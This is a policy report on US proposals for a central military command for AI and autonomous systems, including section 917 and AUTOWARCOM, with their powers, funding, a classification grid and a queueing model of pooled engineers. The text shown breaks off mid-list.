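# Central technical commands for military AI and the copying of military organisations in arms races

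## What a central technical command is

A central technical command is a single military body with main responsibility for a technology that several armed services need. Armies, navies and air forces all use drones, computer networks and artificial intelligence (AI), and each can hire its own specialists and buy its own equipment. A government that founds a central technical command moves much of this work into one organisation, usually under one senior officer. The largest current plan is the US Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

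How much such a body can do depends on four powers. The first is power over people, which covers recruiting, training, assigning and promoting the specialists. The second is power over money, which covers writing the budget and signing contracts. The third is power over testing and standards, which covers deciding what equipment must be able to do, whether it works, and whether the services' systems can exchange data with each other. The fourth is power over operational use, which means commanding the units on a mission. Very few bodies hold all four in full. Without power over operational use, a body is in effect a supplier to other commanders. If that is the only power it has, it depends on others for all its people and equipment.

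### How the United States divides the four powers

US law separates the military services, such as the Army, which prepare forces, from the organisations that fight with them. Section 7013 of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, gives the Secretary of the Army twelve functions, as printed by the U.S. Government Publishing Office. They include recruiting, training, supplying and equipping (including research and development). Soldiers spend their careers inside their service, which pays and promotes them.

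A combatant command does the fighting. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Combatant Commands* (2024) gives the legal definition of a unified combatant command as one that has "broad, continuing missions" and consists of forces from two or more military departments. Orders go from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander, a four-star officer, bypassing the civilian secretaries and uniformed chiefs of the services. *Form Follows Function*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts eleven of these commands in the United States. Some cover a region, such as Central Command in the Middle East, and others cover a function, such as transport.

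The military departments assign units to the commands. A brigade under Central Command still belongs to the Army, but takes its operational orders from Central Command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that spending on the commands also typically flows through the departments, and it found no public way for Congress to track that spending directly. Congress set the present division of responsibility in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, influenced by the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and the Marine deployment to Beirut in 1983. Some observers blamed problems in both operations on confusion over whether the services or the joint commanders were in charge.

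An ordinary combatant command therefore makes a poor technical command. It can direct the experts and machines that the services send, but it has little say over how many exist. Congress has made exceptions, which gave rise to the phrase "service-like authorities", meaning powers to train, equip and buy that normally belong to a service.

Special Operations Command is the older exception. The statute, *Unified combatant command for special operations forces* (U.S. Government Publishing Office), makes the command's head responsible for preparing a budget, training the assigned forces, setting priorities among requirements and buying equipment peculiar to special operations. But regional commanders run special operations missions in their regions unless the president or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise. The head of Special Operations Command also "monitors" promotions and coordinates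 with the departments on assignments and pay, though the services make the decisions.

Cyber Command received a nearly identical list of powers. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, which contains the statute and its amendments, also shows that the command's purpose changed. In 2016 Congress defined its principal function as preparing cyber forces. The next year Congress removed a subsection on who commands cyber missions, and in January 2021 it replaced the original function with directing and coordinating military cyber operations. The command thus has more of the fourth power than Special Operations Command has by default. In a 2026 U.S. Cyber Command statement, the commander named training, budget control and acquisition as the command's service-like authorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) compares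 these powers to those of the military departments.

Even so, Cyber Command gets its forces from four service components, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, counted almost 440 organisations with about 61,000 military and civilian personnel in cyber operations across the Pentagon. Some of these organisations align with Cyber Command, and others remain with the services. In December 2023 Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to set the same required length of service across the military departments for the most important jobs in the command's operational force. A true service could have set this requirement itself.

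That gap is the main argument for founding a separate service. The Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* reports that supporters of an independent cyber service want flexible pay, direct commissions and careers designed for cyber specialists, with buying and force generation (recruiting, training and equipping units) in one organisation. A new service need not replace a command. In 2019 the United States created both the Space Force, a service, and Space Command, a combatant command. CSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Rethink the Unified Command Plan* describes that pairing as an overcorrection, because it assigned a service chief and a four-star commander to the same mission.

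### Joint offices and development agencies

Two weaker forms can also centralise a technology. One is a joint office in the defence ministry that coordinates what the services do. The Pentagon founded its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 to provide common standards, tools and shared data. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that projects under $15 million stayed with the service or agency that ran them. The center influenced standards and, to some extent, large projects, but it commanded no forces.

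An office of this kind is also easy to move within the hierarchy. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) recounts that the center's successor reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Jack Shanahan, the center's first director, saw the move as a sign that AI was no longer a priority. But Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the new position let it work faster.

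Without control of the services' technology budgets, the research and engineering office has trouble keeping track of their projects, and it cannot set priorities among projects it does not know about. The office estimates that it knows only 70 to 80 per cent of what the services are developing in fields such as AI and hypersonics, according to a Washington Times (2026) account of a GAO report. The services oppose giving it control of these budgets because they say this would cause delay and restrict their autonomy. Their concern is understandable, since they would have to wait for the office's decisions.

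A development agency, such as the American Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), invents technology and hands it to others. In December 2022 Congress told DARPA and Cyber Command to run a joint programme called Constellation, in which DARPA develops cyber tools and Cyber Command puts them into operational use. DARPA influences which capabilities become available but has no authority over missions.

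### A grid for comparing such bodies

Countries use titles loosely, and what one country calls a "command" another may call a battalion. In *The Diffusion of Cyber Forces*, a political science dissertation, Blessing (2020) avoids this problem by classifying military cyber organisations according to two traits that an outsider can observe, the organisational model and the scale of command.

The model depends on who holds primary authority. In the branch model, it lies with a support organisation outside the fighting services, such as military intelligence or a signals corps. In the service model, one fighting service holds it, and in the joint model, two or more share it. The scale reflects the new body's rank and how much it disrupts the existing organisation. A subordinated body fits the new task into an existing command with few changes. A sub-unified body is a new, specialised organisation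 beneath an existing one. A unified body is a new, independent branch, service or combatant command equal in rank to the existing ones. Three models and three scales give nine structures, shown below with examples from Blessing as they stood in 2020.

| Model | Subordinated | Sub-unified | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Israel's Unit 8200 | Finland's Cyber Defence Division (from 2015) | Norway's Cyber Defence Force (from 2012) |
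| Service | Danish Army's 3rd Electronic Warfare Company (2009–2012) | Brazil's Cyber Defence Command (from 2017) | Germany's Cyber and Information Domain Service (from 2017) |
| Joint | France's Cyber Defence Cell (2011–2015) | US Cyber Command (2010–2017) | US Cyber Command (from 2017) |

A command's row in the grid depends on whom it answers to, even if its staff come from several services. Brazil's command employs people from the army, navy and air force, but it answers only to the army and so belongs in the service row. Blessing leaves out civilian intelligence agencies, units made up only of reservists, and teams that only respond to computer incidents. By the same logic, a civilian-run AI office in a ministry falls outside the grid.

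The grid also fits AI and drone commands fairly well. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes AUTOWARCOM as the military's twelfth combatant command, so as announced it belongs in the unified joint cell. A smaller body with a similar name is harder to place. In April 2026 the head of US Southern Command, the combatant command for Central and South America, ordered his command to create its own Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (U.S. Southern Command, 2026). It probably belongs in the sub-unified joint cell, because it is a new specialist organisation under an existing joint command.

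The official status of Southern Command's new body was less clear. Later that month Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command of autonomous warfare" (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). DefenseScoop (2026) could not establish whether he meant this body or another one. Blessing's definition also requires at least two services to have set up their own major commands beneath a sub-unified joint body. If Southern Command's organisation is closer to a task force, it belongs one column to the left.

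A body's cell in the grid shows its place in the hierarchy but not its powers. Cyber Command has been in the unified joint cell since 2017, but its power over money grew in December 2022, when Congress ordered the departments to give it management of a large set of shared cyber programmes within five years. A command can also rely on another body to buy for it. In *Autonomous Warfare*, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys from commercial firms, describes itself as the "commercial engine" of a new sub-unified command for autonomous warfare. The unit runs the competitions that select equipment, so a good part of the buying happens outside the command.

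### Military AI, autonomy and drones

Military AI is any use by armed forces of software for tasks such as recognising objects, predicting events or drafting text. It ranges from software that helps people plan to software that selects a target and directs a weapon at it. In one example of planning, the CSIS analysts gave a language model more than 600 texts on strategy and military history and had it propose new layouts for the US combatant commands. Many uses have little to do with weapons. The early projects of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center included predicting when equipment would need repair and improving soldiers' health.

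Autonomy is distinct from AI. It is the degree to which a machine carries out a task without a person once someone has switched it on. A drone is a vehicle with no crew aboard. AI, autonomy and drones often occur together, but not always. A pilot on the ground can steer a drone by video link with no AI involved. A sea mine that explodes when a hull passes acts without a person, but it uses a trigger and no AI. A program that summarises intelligence reports is AI but does not control a vehicle. An aircraft that loses its radio link and finds its target by image recognition combines all three. UAS Vision's *SOUTHCOM Establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reproduces Southern Command's announcement, which keeps some of these distinctions by listing "autonomous, semi-autonomous, and unmanned" systems separately. A command for "autonomous warfare" may therefore own thousands of remotely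 piloted aircraft but have no authority over the planning software at headquarters.

### From a new command to a rival's response

Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. For example, image recognition software that checks crops from the air needs almost no changes to detect vehicles for a military buyer.

Copying means adopting an organisation because another state has it. Scholars usually call this emulation or imitation. Blessing distinguishes model diffusion, in which adopters reproduce one specific design, from principle diffusion, in which a general idea spreads and each adopter builds its own version. He argues that cyber forces spread by principle diffusion. Two states may also create similar organisations independently because they face the same problem, which is not copying.

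In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure and lead them to respond. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict, because neither can tell whether the other's preparations are defensive.

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement keeps it. Common methods include inspections, satellite imagery and data exchanges, all of which depend on something an outsider can observe or count.

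Together these ideas suggest a chain of cause and effect. A state founds a command for military AI. Rivals notice it because a headquarters has a name and a commander, whereas the capability behind it is much harder to observe. Blessing found the same contrast in cyber forces, whose weapons are digital and short-lived and whose costs are largely secret. The rivals may conclude that the founding state leads in the technology or intends to use it, though that state may have done little more than regroup existing offices. They respond, perhaps with a command of their own or with more spending on weapons. Neither side can check what the other has, so an early mistake can persist through every later round of responses.

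## Proposals for a single American command for military AI and autonomy

Since 2020, American writers, senators and officials have proposed at least five central technical commands for new technology, which differ in what they would centralise. The proposals from outside government would bring together experts in adopting inventions, or experts in data, networks and AI. The two with official backing, a provision in the Senate's defence bill and AUTOWARCOM, focus on drones and other unmanned systems and cover AI mainly as the software that steers them.

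### Proposals from outside government

In *The Case for a Unified Future Warfare Command*, Safi Bahcall (2020) argued that the American military invents plenty of technology but is slow to adopt it. His main example is radar. In 1922, two engineers at the US Navy's research laboratory noticed that a passing ship disturbed their radio signal and suggested using the effect to find enemy vessels. The Navy rejected the idea, and rejected it again eight years later when the same engineers found they could detect aircraft. When Pearl Harbor was attacked in 1941, an early warning radar in Hawaii was still in field tests.

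Bahcall's proposed command would bring together the people who move inventions from the laboratory to military units. They would learn to translate between engineers and soldiers, spot what keeps a product from being useful, and persuade colleagues over whom they have no authority. Bahcall counted 76 research laboratories and agencies already in the Pentagon and did not want another. The laboratories would stay with the services and with agencies such as DARPA.

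Of the four powers, this command would mainly hold power over people, with its own training programme and career ladder. It would have a limited budget for fast, small purchases, while the services kept the large engineering projects. It would also track experiments across all the forces, though Bahcall does not propose that it decide which equipment passes. It would command no missions. Bahcall wants its remit to be narrow because he blames the failure of Joint Forces Command on decades of added duties. Defense Secretary Robert Gates closed that command in 2010.

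The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposed a much larger reorganisation in September 2025. As Waterman (2025), in *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach to Key Technologies*, describes it, the project's report treats sensors, AI and autonomy as connected gears. Sensors supply data, AI turns the data into options for a commander, and autonomous weapons carry out the decision. The report recommends three new bodies:

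- A Digital Command would take over the work of Cyber Command and add electronic warfare and influence operations. It would help control the flow of data from sensors through AI systems to autonomous weapons.
- A Digital Warfare Corps, in effect a new service, would supply the people.
- A Joint Warfighting and Innovation Command would develop new ways of fighting and fund new technology. Its budget would eventually be one per cent of US defence spending.

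This proposal spreads the four powers over several organisations. The corps would control personnel, the Digital Command would control operational use, and the innovation command would control much of the money and probably testing. A project official compared the corps and the Digital Command to the Space Force and Space Command, but conceded that the analogy is imperfect. The CSIS analysts called that pairing an overcorrection.

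In 2026, Ed Timperlake proposed merging AI with Cyber Command. The merger would need no new headquarters and would put AI under a commander who already has service-like authorities and directs missions. The merged command would depend on the four services for its specialists, as Cyber Command does.

### Section 917 of the Senate's defence bill

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a provision for a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. Section 917, as printed in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), provides that the president "may establish" the command, whereas neighbouring sections on Southern Command and Indo-Pacific Command use "shall". Nearly every duty in section 917 applies only if the command exists, so the president can decline to create it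 without breaking any rule. Senator Tim Kaine, who supported the amendment, called it "permissive, not mandatory" in Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* and said it would let the Pentagon work out with the committee what the command might look like.

The command would combine air, land, surface and underwater unmanned vehicles, swarms, defences against drones, and the AI that makes the vehicles autonomous. Section 917 excludes space systems, autonomous cyber capabilities, nuclear command and control, and the sensors and warning systems for air and missile defence. Excluding cyber makes the command nearly the opposite of the Digital Command, which would have cyber forces at its core.

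Its share of the four powers would be uneven:

| Power | What the commander would get | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Component commands in the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force, with dedicated careers, promotion tracks and training | Careers stay inside each service's personnel system |
| Money | A separate category in the defence budget and some authority to sign contracts | The Secretary of Defense decides whether to delegate the contracting |
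| Testing and standards | The leading role in operational testing of all unmanned systems, and joint standards | The Pentagon's testing director keeps oversight of the programmes on the director's own list |
| Operational use | Subordinate commands for the regional commanders, at the new command's expense | The regional commanders direct those forces unless they hand over control or the secretary intervenes |

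The commander's strongest power would be over operational testing, which means trying equipment under realistic conditions to see whether it would work in combat. The commander would decide whether a system is effective and suitable, choose the test ranges, draw up the test plans and issue independent reports. A service could still develop its own drone, but it would no longer be its main judge. But the new command would have its own conflict of interest, because the same subordinate headquarters would write the requirements for unmanned systems and exercise special testing authorities over them.

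The commander could buy limited quantities of new equipment for experiments, tests, prototypes and first use in the field, up to $20 million per contract, or 4,000 drones at an assumed price of $5,000 each. The commander could also buy anything that a military department already lists in a catalogue or online marketplace with agreed prices. The $20 million limit does not cover these purchases, so the catalogue could become the main route for buying in bulk. The services would then still influence what the command buys, because they decide what goes into the catalogue.

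The separate budget category would make the command's spending easier for Congress to track than that of an ordinary combatant command. The category would have to include all resources for generating, training, equipping and sustaining unmanned forces. The secretary would also have to report to Congress on the command every year.

### Why the committee chose a command over a service

The committee considered creating a new military service or leaving unmanned systems with the existing ones. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, an official called the discussion "very long, very spirited and very useful". The committee's staff said that the Ukrainian and Russian drone forces had influenced the senators.

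One reason to create a command rather than a drone service is that the American services are mostly organised around domains such as land, sea and air, and unmanned systems operate in all of them. "It's not a new domain," a staff member told reporters, according to Defense One. A drone service would therefore overlap with every existing service, whereas a command can draw on each of them.

Another reason is that members believed warfare was changing so quickly that the Pentagon needed "some measure of centralization", according to a staff member quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The committee also had in mind Replicator, an earlier Pentagon drone programme. In DefenseScoop's *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems* (2026), a staff member said that Replicator's managers bought equipment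 without a coherent way of turning it into trained units for the combatant commanders.

The staff also described the centralisation as temporary. The command would build up the unmanned forces and hand force generation to the services "sometime in the future". A command suits this plan better than a service, because a service's own recruits and careers would make it hard to dissolve. But section 917 sets no date or condition for the handover. It would also create component commands, promotion tracks and a budget category, which would give people a reason to keep the arrangement.

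Section 921 of the same bill would also require the Navy and the Air Force to submit plans within 180 days for putting most or all of their smaller unmanned systems under a single accountable official. This requirement does not depend on the new command, so the bill would push each department to centralise internally even if the president never established the command.

### AUTOWARCOM, from announcement to start date

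In April 2026, Hegseth spoke of a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare. On 30 September, in a speech at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia, he instead announced a full combatant command under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he promised it "service-like authorities" and said it would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". Drone users and manufacturers would work together directly to change designs in short cycles. Hegseth also wants to move money and decisions closer to frontline units. This seems to conflict with creating a central headquarters, and the plan does not yet explain how the two fit together.

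A temporary team called Project Agincourt has about a year to prepare the command, which does not exist yet. The team's chief executive, Owen West, is responsible for strategic risk, resources and scale. He is a Marine Corps veteran and former energy trader who took leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit. The chief operating officer, Max Strasiser, is responsible for how the equipment works in combat. He is a Navy SEAL senior chief petty officer who has led the development of unmanned systems for special operations. Both report directly to Hegseth.

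On 30 November West and Strasiser sent a one-page memo to senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and the heads of defence agencies. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists its dates:

- By 4 December 2026, Project Agincourt was to send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
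- By 31 December, it is to confer with Congress on the command's proposed acquisition and service-like authorities.
- By 7 January 2027, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander.
- By 1 October 2027, the command is to reach initial operational capability, meaning that it can begin its work in a basic form.

West and Strasiser also wrote that the command's mission had official approval. The mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing the forces and industry together to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on defence and lost equipment than the United States spends on the attack. The mission covers producing and using unmanned systems in large numbers, but does not give the command general responsibility for military AI.

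It is still undecided how many of the four powers AUTOWARCOM will hold, and the details depend on the talks with Congress. Besides service-like authorities, it may get some power over missions, because Hegseth has promised to combine procurement with operations. Section 917 is the most detailed written version of such a command, but Hegseth may want more than it offers, since its $20 million ceiling on contracts for new equipment is low for a command meant to buy in large quantities.

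Under the memo's fallback, if Congress passes no legislation, the Secretary of Defense "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent reports that a new unified combatant command requires statutory authorisation. Founding the headquarters may still be easier than giving it powers, because section 917 itself refers to section 161 of Title 10, the existing provision under which presidents establish combatant commands. Special Operations Command and Cyber Command have their budget and acquisition powers by statute, whereas a secretary can delegate only authority that the office already holds, and a later secretary could take it back. Under the fallback, AUTOWARCOM could open on time with a commander but with weaker and less permanent powers than those two commands.

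### The services' own commands

Hegseth said in October that each service will set up a component command for AUTOWARCOM (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Special Operations Command and Cyber Command already get their forces this way, and section 917 and Bahcall's proposal have the same structure.

The Army acted first, the day after the Quantico speech. On 1 October, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the Army's vice chief of staff to establish the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM). Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reports that Telle also told the Army's head of acquisition to make one office responsible for buying the service's priority autonomous systems. Telle wrote in his memo that he was acting on guidance from Hegseth's speech.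 The memo did not name a leader for FASCOM.

FASCOM is the obvious candidate to become the Army's component of AUTOWARCOM. It also shows how a service can centralise alongside the Pentagon and still protect its position, since the Army will have its own command for autonomous systems and its own purchasing office well before AUTOWARCOM opens. If the other services do the same, AUTOWARCOM's commander will have to negotiate with several established organisations, each with its own staff and contracts.

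### Responsibility for AI software, data and models

The Pentagon's main central office for AI is still the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which senior Biden administration officials ordered created in late 2021. According to DefenseScoop, it absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office of the chief data officer, a team of software engineers called the Defense Digital Service, the data platform Advana, and Project Maven, a programme that began by using AI to analyse drone video. Hegseth later made Emil Michael the department's single chief technology officer, with authority to set its direction on AI, according to The Rio Times' *Inside America’s $1.5T A.I. War Plan*.

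Neither section 917 nor the approved mission of AUTOWARCOM transfers any of this to the new command. Section 917 covers AI only where it is "associated" with unmanned systems, and the rest of the Senate bill treats AI separately. For example, Breaking Defense reported that the bill directs the Defense Department as a whole to set up a system for deploying AI agents and write security standards for them. The budget request makes a similar division. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular Appropriations* lists $53.6 billion for drone production and, separately, $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure.

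Responsibility for software, data and models therefore stays with the digital office and the chief technology officer, and in practice also with the services. This arrangement is far from unified. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, a descendant of Project Maven, the core of its effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, but every service still builds its own software alongside it, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

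A command like the one in section 917 would clearly be responsible for an image recognition model on board a drone, but not for a language model that drafts staff papers. Responsibility is less clear for a model that runs at a headquarters, picks out targets from satellite images and sends their coordinates to a hundred drones. The drones would come under the new command, while the model and its training data would probably come from the digital office or a service. Section 917 adds to the uncertainty by letting the commander buy "command and control" equipment related to unmanned systems. Neither section 917 nor the approved mission settles who would decide when to update such a model, or who would answer for its mistakes.

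### The defence bill in early December 2026

The Senate committee approved its bill on 10 June by 18 votes to 9 and reported it to the full Senate five days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. On 14 July a motion to begin debate on the bill won 50 votes to 46 but failed because it needed 60. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, includes the Senate's provision for the command among the unresolved differences between the two bills.

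The provision also has opponents outside Congress. In its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026), the Air & Space Forces Association asked the committee's leaders to leave it out, arguing mainly that drones should be developed alongside the crewed vehicles they work with.

Committee leaders were still working on a final text at the end of November, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported. A few days later, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* cited signals from the head of the House Armed Services Committee as a reason for doubt about the command. If Congress does not enact a bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and work starts again under the Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in November. The choice of a commander, due by 7 January, could therefore reach the president before the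 command has any basis in new law.

### The money

AUTOWARCOM's finances depend on the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which the Pentagon formed in 2025 out of the Replicator programme. Sources differ on the group's full name. Inside Government Contracts and DefenseScoop use this one, Defense One and MeriTalk write "Defense Autonomous Working Group", and *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, has "Departmental Autonomous Warfighting Group". The Cipher Brief also reports that internal documents show an intention to turn the group into a unified combatant command.

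The group started with about $225 million. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, more than 240 times as much and more than the $52.8 billion it requested for the entire Marine Corps. The request includes almost $74 billion in total for drones and counter-drone systems, according to Inside Government Contracts. Nearly three quarters of that money would therefore go through this one group, a more centralised arrangement than anything in section 917.

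But the Pentagon put only about $1 billion of the request into the regular defence budget. It placed the other $53.6 billion, or 98 per cent, in a separate $350 billion package that it wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that allows the Senate to approve spending by simple majority. Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the money to start AUTOWARCOM was also to come from this package and that its passage was in doubt.

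The package now looks dead. The House's budget resolution in July allowed only $60 billion for defence reconciliation, and the group's share alone would have used almost nine tenths of that. As of mid-November the Senate had not adopted a resolution, and without one there can be no reconciliation bill. From January the Republicans will no longer have the majorities they need. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not provide the money, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense Topline*. He said the administration would look for "different vehicles" for it.

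Regular appropriations could cover a small part of the Pentagon's request for the autonomous warfare group. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion from the administration's one-time request into the annual defence budget to make the funding predictable. MeriTalk reports that the bill includes an additional $3 billion for the group. If this comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, the group would get about $4 billion, roughly 7 per cent of what the Pentagon asked for but almost 18 times what the group had before.

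Even this money may come late. A stopgap law keeps the Pentagon at its 2026 funding levels until 11 December and generally prevents it from starting new programmes. In Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*, Representative Joe Courtney said Congress will probably extend the stopgap into March, with exceptions for some urgent programmes. In that case, Project Agincourt would spend about half its year of preparation without the new money, unless the autonomous warfare group got an exception.

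## What pooling experts in one command gains and costs

Supporters of a central technical command give five main reasons for creating one. Scarce specialists can help every service instead of one. A single buyer can order in bulk. Common standards let the services exchange data and compare test results. Specialists get a career in which their skill counts towards promotion. Finally, a lesson one unit learns can reach all the others. Each benefit has a drawback, and a defence ministry can get some of them without creating a command.

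### Scarce specialists in a shared queue

When each service employs its own AI engineers, the Navy's engineers can be idle in a week when the Army's have a long backlog. A pool avoids this, because any free engineer can take the next request. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of the time this can save. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from a real command.

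Suppose the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have one team of engineers, which serves only that service and handles one task at a time. Requests arrive at random (a Poisson process), task lengths vary at random (an exponential distribution), and each team is busy 80 per cent of the time. The average wait before a team starts on a request is then

$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,T$$

where ρ is the share of time the team is busy and *T* is the average length of a task. With ρ = 0.8, the wait is four task-lengths. If a task takes a week, the service waits four weeks for work to start and gets its result after five.

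Now let the four teams share one queue. The average wait becomes

$$W = \frac{C}{c\,(1-\rho)}\,T, \qquad C = \frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \dfrac{a^c}{c!\,(1-\rho)}}$$

Here *c* is the number of teams (4), *a* is the total workload (*c* × ρ = 3.2), and *C* is the probability that all the teams are busy when a new request arrives. *C* is about 0.60, so the wait is 0.60 / (4 × 0.2), or about 0.75 task-lengths. The same people deliver a result in 1.75 weeks instead of five.

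But engineers in a central pool may need longer for each task, because they know less about the unit that asked for help. Longer tasks also keep the teams busier, which lengthens the queue. The table shows both effects, with all times in units of the original task length.

| Arrangement | Share of time busy | Average wait | Wait plus work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate teams | 80% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
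| One pool, tasks as before | 80% | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| One pool, tasks 10% longer | 88% | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| One pool, tasks 17% longer | 94% | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| One pool, tasks 25% longer | 100% | no limit | no limit |

If tasks take about 17 per cent longer, pooling no longer saves any time, and at 25 per cent the backlog grows without limit. Teams with more slack can absorb a larger slowdown. If they were busy only half the time to begin with, tasks could take about 43 per cent longer before the pool became slower than separate teams. A command that pools specialists and then cuts their number to save money could therefore easily end up slower than the arrangement it replaced.

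The model treats engineers as interchangeable, although someone who works on sonar may be little help with satellite images. It assumes that the services' busy periods are independent, but a war would probably bring urgent requests from all four at once, which is when a pool helps least. It also assumes that engineers handle requests in order of arrival, while a real headquarters would let a powerful commander jump the queue. The number of requests might also rise once the services no longer paid for the engineers themselves. The saving comes from the shared queue, not the headquarters, so four services that agreed to lend each other their engineers would get the same result.

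### Distance from the users

The queue also contains only the requests that somebody thought to make. A captain who does not know that software could solve a problem will not ask a distant command for help. In *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* (2025), Nolan Sweeney, an Air Force officer, therefore argues that AI engineers should work inside ordinary units. He imagines an engineer who joins a fighter squadron and first notices that pilots miss planning meetings because drawing up schedules takes so long. Later the engineer finds harder problems, such as planning fuel stops for four aircraft protecting a valuable target when at least two must always stay with it. If their refuelling plane moves to an unplanned position, the pilots must work out when each pair has to leave for fuel. The arithmetic is simple and a program could do it at once, but pilots who are also flying and watching for attackers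 tend to fall back on rough rules.

The squadron is invented, but Sweeney also cites the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used AI to improve its artillery fire under a leader who understood technology, operations and contracting. One success does not show that embedded engineers generally do better than a central team. His proposal is also not fully decentralised, because he wants one general to lead the Air Force's AI work for six to ten years. He quotes a senior member of the former Joint Forces Command who needed a year to learn the job and was a "lame duck" after eighteen months.

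Separating experts from the forces they support matters more in combat than in software development. In its letter against section 917, the Air & Space Forces Association quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who warns that a separate command would put a "seam" between the drones and the commander responsible for the battle, and that an enemy would exploit it. Mark Cancian of CSIS also thinks it would be a very bad idea for the command to take over drone operations for all the services, because drones have to work closely with the forces around them. He is quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project*, which draws on interviews by Defense One. Section 917 partly addresses this objection by normally leaving the regional commanders in charge of missions.

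A compromise is to train and manage specialists centrally but station them with users. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended an AI team at each of the eleven combatant commands, with some developers working alongside the units. AFCEA's *Specialized Teams Could Lift Combatant Commands' Use of AI* describes teams of data scientists, modellers, testers and software engineers, who would adapt tools from elsewhere and share their own. This brings specialists closer to users but splits the pool into eleven smaller ones, so it loses some of the reduction in waiting time that pooling brings.

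### One buyer and one set of standards

Each service has traditionally developed drones for its own missions. According to DefenseScoop, this created "stovepipes", or separate systems and strategies with few connections between them. A single buyer can refuse to pay for a drone that does not use the common radio link or data format. It can also run one test instead of the four that the services might have run separately.

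Data has the same problem. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth complains that much of the Pentagon's data is "stranded" in separate programmes and databases. He gave the services and other parts of the department 30 days to send catalogues of their data to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A model that has to recognise vehicles in every climate benefits from images from all the services, but developers can train it on those images only if they know they exist.

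But the Pentagon already has a single buyer for most unmanned systems, and it is not a command. On 29 June 2026 Hegseth created a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems, an official who answers to the deputy secretary. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) (the Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department), this official can:

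- direct how the services buy unmanned systems, and order changes to their budget submissions
- set and enforce joint technical standards
- decide when a system is ready for mass production, and stop its delivery to units
- hire staff directly, with an exemption from hiring freezes

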